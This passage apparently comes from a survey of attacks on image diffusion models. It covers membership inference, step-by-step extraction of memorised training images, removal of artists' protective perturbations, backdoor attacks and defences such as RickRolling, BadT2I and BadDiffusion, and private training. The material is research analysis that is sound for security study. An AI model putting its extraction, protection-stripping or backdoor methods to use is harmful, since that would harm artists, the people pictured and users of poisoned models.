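| SecMI | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PIA | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| PFAMI | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three attacks fell to chance or just above it. Liang and You point out that developers trained these models for only one pass over the data, which barely lowers the loss on each training image. Random noise in the measurement can easily hide such a small difference. One pass over a vast dataset weakened membership attacks on language models for the same reason.

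Attacks that use the model's gradients did somewhat better. On the matched images for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of them identified 70 per cent of training images but wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the others. The classifier that ignored the diffusion model identified 46 per cent and wrongly flagged 39 per cent, so the gradients seem to contain some information about membership. But an artist could hardly use a test with a 27 per cent false-positive rate as evidence in a copyright case. The attacker also needs the model's weights and a set of known training images to train the detector.

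Fine-tuned models can be much more exposed. Joseph and Hoshen fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on MS-COCO and subtracted each image's log loss under the original model from its log loss under the fine-tuned one. With 20 queries per image, this identified 98.5 per cent of the fine-tuning images at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The original model is public, so anyone could make the same comparison. Weaker attacks can still fail on fine-tuned models. The three attacks in the table failed on Kohaku-XL, whose developers fine-tuned it with only one pass over 5.2 million drawings.

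Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, propose changing the caption instead of the image. They argue that the encoder smooths away small changes to pixels and the added noise hides the rest, whereas the text reaches the denoiser without noise. Their attack uses a language model to rewrite the caption in several ways, generates pictures from the new versions and measures how closely the best matches resemble the original image. If the image model was trained on the original, small changes to the caption should still produce something similar. They report that, on matched LAION images, this attack outperforms earlier ones, including those that use the model's internal values. It needs only prompts and pictures, so it can run on commercial services.

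### Extraction of training images

As with language models, weak membership results don't rule out extraction. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues extracted pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 as follows:

1. They found the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training data and collected their captions.
2. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in total.
3. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical, since different random noise normally produces different pictures.
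4. They compared the flagged pictures with the training images.

The attack extracted 94 copies that met a strict limit on pixel distance, and the team found 15 more by eye, for a total of 109. That is about one for every 3,200 captions, even though the team had picked the captions most likely to work. Most of the copies were photographs of a recognisable person.

Duplication was the main reason the attack worked. It succeeded mostly on images that appeared at least 100 times in the training data, although the team had searched only for duplicated images. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) suggests that heavy duplication is necessary but not sufficient for Stable Diffusion to memorise an image. It cites an estimate that almost a third of the two billion images used to train Stable Diffusion 1 are near-duplicates. It also reports extracting images from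 Midjourney, a commercial system with private weights.

Other models can memorise images that appear only once. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 500 most unusual training images from Imagen, a Google model with two billion parameters, and succeeded with three, none of which had duplicates in the training data. They used the same approach on Stable Diffusion and extracted nothing in 10,000 attempts. Imagen is more than twice as large, and Google trained it for longer on less data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences was responsible.

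Small models allow a more complete count of memorised images. The CIFAR-10 models take no prompts. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that this makes extraction harder, because an attacker can't steer the models towards a memorised image. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues therefore generated about a million pictures from their 16 models and compared them with the training set. They found copies of 1,280 images, or 2.5 per cent of the dataset. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the data and retrained, the number fell only to 986. Removing duplicates should help more on web-scale data, where extraction depends more strongly on duplication.

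The images that are easiest to extract can be the hardest to identify by membership inference, as can happen with text that appears on many web pages. The CIFAR-10 images that were hardest to identify with LiRA were all duplicates, which a model is most likely to reproduce. An artist whose picture appears on hundreds of websites may therefore learn more by prompting the model with the picture's caption than by running a membership test.

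### Protective perturbations on artists' images

Some artists use adversarial examples to defend their work. Tools such as Glaze and Mist add a faint perturbation to a picture before the artist publishes it, so that a diffusion model produces a distorted result when someone tries to edit the picture or imitate its style. Many of these tools use PGD to find the perturbation that most increases the denoising loss, and some also target the encoder.

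*Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) tests whether the perturbation fools the denoiser. Xue and Chen ran PGD separately on latent-space and pixel-space diffusion models, then used each model to edit the perturbed pictures. The table gives the resulting rise in FID. A larger rise means more damage to the edited pictures.

| Model | Denoiser | Works on | Rise at 4/255 | Rise at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
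| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | U-Net | Latents | 68 | 181 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | U-Net | Pixels | 2 | 1 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Transformer | Latents | 36 | 89 |
| Guided Diffusion | U-Net | Pixels | 0 | 1 |

Xue and Chen tested the first two models, both U-Nets, on the same pictures, and the attack damaged only the one that works on latents. It also damaged DiT, a diffusion transformer that works on latents. The weakness therefore depends on the encoder, and replacing the U-Net with a transformer doesn't remove it.

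Xue and Chen's explanation is that an encoder can magnify a perturbation by as much as ten times, while a denoiser has learned to cope with noise. A rough calculation illustrates this. Diffusion models usually represent pixels on a scale from −1 to 1, where a change of 16/255 becomes about 0.13. Halfway through the noising process, where aₜ = 0.5, that change has shrunk to about 0.09, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, about eight times larger. If an encoder first magnified the change tenfold, the change would be larger than the noise.

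The failure of attacks on pixel models is weaker evidence than their success on latent models, because a better attack on pixel models may exist. Xue and Chen used attacks that other researchers had designed for latent models and an attack through the whole editing process.

They also used a pixel model, DeepFloyd IF, to clean protected pictures. Their method shrinks the picture, adds a little noise, and then uses the model to remove the noise and enlarge the result. Removing the noise also removes the perturbation, and the user doesn't need to know which tool created it. The table shows the FID of edited pictures that had been protected with AdvDM, a PGD-based method, at 16/255. Without protection, the FID was 166.

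| Cleaning before editing | FID after editing |
|---|---|
| None | 297 |
| JPEG compression | 296 |
| A latent diffusion model | 300 |
| Cropping and resizing | 210 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 161 |

JPEG compression left the protection intact, but DeepFloyd IF removed it completely. DeepFloyd IF was also the best cleaner for the other protection methods that Xue and Chen tested. Once an artist posts protected pictures online, a copyist can save them until a new cleaning method appears, and the artist can't change the protection on those copies.

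Changing the model could weaken the protection in a similar way. The DiT experiments used a new perturbation made for that model, so they show that the method also works on DiT, but they do not show whether a picture protected against Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also protected against DiT. Stable Diffusion 3 has a new autoencoder, so a perturbation made for the old one would remain useful only if it transferred to the new encoder.

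### Backdoors

A backdoor attacker can put the trigger in a diffusion model's starting noise or in the prompt, and can make it change the picture in almost any way. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences. It tests backdoors that produce a fixed picture, add a patch, replace one object with another or change the style.

Attack success rate alone is a poor measure here. If a prompt asks for a dog on a beach and the trigger is meant to turn the dog into a cat, a picture of a cat indoors achieves the attacker's goal, but the missing beach may reveal that something is wrong. Lin and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether the target appeared and how much of the rest of the prompt the image matched. The table gives results for three attacks that replace dogs with cats.

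| Attack | What the attacker changes | ASR, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Rest of prompt preserved | ASR with synonyms | ASR, Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | Text encoder | 96.8% | 5.5% | 100.0% | 83.7% |
| BadT2I | Denoiser, through training | 40.3% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 8.3% |
| EvilEdit | Attention weights that link text and image | 61.1% | 85.3% | 45.0% | 52.6% |

EvilEdit needs no training data and takes about 17 seconds. An attack modelled on BadNets, which only mislabels part of the training data, had an attack success rate of 34.1 per cent when used to add a patch, although BadNets nearly always works on classifiers of small images. Lin and colleagues suggest that the result may be poor because their prompts were more complex than those in the original evaluation. The model also handled ordinary prompts very badly, so this was a weak test of the attack.

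Whether a backdoor in a diffusion model works can depend on the number of sampling steps, a problem that classifiers don't have. BadDiffusion, which puts its trigger in the starting noise, reproduced its target picture with a mean squared error of 0.02 on a CIFAR-10 model. When Lin and colleagues switched to DDIM, a common sampling method that takes fewer steps, the error rose to 0.36. Users often change the sampling method to save time, which could accidentally disable this backdoor. Another attack, TrojDiff, worked equally well with both methods. Larger pictures were also harder to attack. On 256 × 256 photographs of faces, BadDiffusion's error was 0.26, even though half of the training data was poisoned. Longer training might have reduced this error.

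Lin and colleagues state that defences for classifiers can't be applied directly to diffusion models, but several of the ideas have been adapted. Elijah, a defence for models without prompts, tries to reconstruct the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does for classifiers. It searches for a pattern that shifts the model's output throughout the denoising process, then retrains the model to ignore it. It raised BadDiffusion's error from 0.02 to 0.36 with little loss of image quality, but it barely affected TrojDiff and had no effect on an attack with an invisible trigger. TERD also reconstructs the trigger and uses it to screen the starting noise. It made no mistakes on three attacks, although the test didn't include the invisible trigger.

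Changing the prompt before it reaches the model resembles ONION's filtering of text. Replacing words with synonyms cut the ASR from 88.7 to 40.0 per cent for an attack that teaches the model a new word as its trigger but, as the table shows, made RickRolling and BadT2I more successful. Their triggers, a lookalike letter and an invisible character, can survive when the surrounding words change. Versions of the same defence that alter individual characters might work better against such triggers.

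T2IShield, which looks for unusual attention patterns and edits the model, reduced the attack success rate to zero for all five object-replacement attacks, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary prompts to zero. This doesn't show that the defence works, because either it made the models unusable or something went wrong in the test.

Pruning might also work on some diffusion models. In a small convolutional model with a BadDiffusion backdoor, a few units responded much more strongly to the trigger than to ordinary noise, as Fine-Pruning assumes. In Stable Diffusion with a different backdoor, the differences in response were spread fairly evenly across units, so there was no obvious set to prune.

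The results for Stable Diffusion 2.0 show that attack success can change even between versions of a U-Net model. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower ASRs on version 2.0 to better training on more varied data. But attacks that changed the picture's style remained about as successful, with ASRs of 90 to 96 per cent. The benchmark doesn't include a diffusion transformer.

### Private training

DP-SGD's guarantee applies to diffusion models too, but early attempts to use it went badly. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues found that training on CIFAR-10 consistently failed, even with a privacy budget of about 50, which is far too loose to give a meaningful guarantee. Either gradient clipping or added noise alone was enough to cause the failure. Duan and colleagues also failed to train a usable model with DP-SGD. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (Hu and Pang, 2023) did report results on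 photographs of faces and medical images. In models trained without DP-SGD, an attack based on the denoising loss identified every training image at a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent. DP-SGD weakened the attack but severely reduced image quality.

Diffusion models train for a long time, which probably makes the problem worse, because more updates require more noise in each. The gradient for one image also varies with the randomly drawn diffusion step and noise. A developer could average the gradient over several draws before clipping it, as De and colleagues did with augmented copies of images, but this takes more computation.

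Private diffusion models may still be possible despite these failures. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues mention other work that applied DP-SGD to small diffusion models without a large loss of quality. Pretraining on public images may also help, as it did for private classifiers.

Developers can also choose defences that come without a guarantee. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, lists three such methods: SMP-LoRA, DualMD and DistillMD. It describes SMP-LoRA as a fine-tuning method that hides whether an image was in the training data while keeping image quality high. Tests of the three methods used Stable Diffusion 1.5 or small models. Their average results could hide heavy leakage about a few unusual images, as average results did for the classifier defences that Aerni and colleagues re-tested.

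### From U-Nets to diffusion transformers

The gap between older test models and current systems also exists among diffusion models. Many of the methods above were built for Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, both released in 2022. Stable Diffusion 3, released in 2024, differs from them in nearly every part that an attack might use.

| Part | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Methods affected |
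|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | U-Net | Transformer | Pruning, edits to attention |
| Training target | Noise | Direction from noise to image | Membership attacks |
| Latent | 4 channels | 16 channels | Protective perturbations |
| Text encoders | One | Three | Backdoors in prompts |

FLUX, another widely used family, also combines a transformer with the new training target. Yet researchers still use the older models. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025), for example, reports experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and RealisticVision, all U-Nets.

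The new training target, known as flow matching, changes what the network estimates. Training mixes an image x with noise ε in the proportion z = sx + (1 − s)ε, where s runs from zero to one, and the network estimates v = x − ε. An attacker can still recover a noise estimate from the network's output v̂:

ε̂ = z − s v̂, so ‖ε − ε̂‖² = s² ‖v − v̂‖²

At any one noise level, the two errors differ only by the constant factor s², so ranking images by either error gives the same order. The basic loss attack should therefore still run on a flow-matching model, but the attacker has to find the best noise level again. Joseph and Hoshen found that this level depends on the training target. They report that most existing attacks, designed around noise prediction, become much less accurate on models with other targets, while their own attack remains accurate.

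*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) provides the clearest test of memorisation on a newer model and presents a way to stop models from reproducing training images. The researchers took 500 prompts known to trigger memorised images in earlier versions of Stable Diffusion and ran them on Stable Diffusion 3. Only 32 produced images whose similarity to training images exceeded a fixed threshold. The researchers also had to adapt the defence, because the older models connect text to the image in separate attention layers, whereas Stable Diffusion 3 processes text and image tokens together. They did this by isolating the part of the processing in which the image draws on the text. The adapted version gave the best balance between preventing copies and following the prompt, but 32 prompts are too few to show how well it works in general.

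The drop from 500 prompts to 32 doesn't prove that transformers memorise less. The prompts came from a search of the older models' training data. Stable Diffusion 3 was trained on different data, so it may have memorised other images that those prompts don't trigger. A fair comparison would require repeating the search for duplicates in the new training set, which outsiders can't do because the developer hasn't published it.

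A controlled experiment suggests that duplicates in the training data affect both architectures. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) describes training a CIFAR-10 model and a diffusion transformer on data with some images repeated. Both models memorised the repeated images and still produced new pictures based on the rest. The lower rate on Stable Diffusion 3 could therefore easily come from its training data.

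Qi and colleagues also ran their membership tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5, another transformer, and on commercial generators from OpenAI and Google. They report that their caption-based attack again outperformed earlier ones. The attack doesn't use the denoising loss or any part of the network, so it needs less adapting for a new architecture. Its measured accuracy is less certain on the commercial systems than on models with public training data, because outsiders can't confirm which images the developers used for training.
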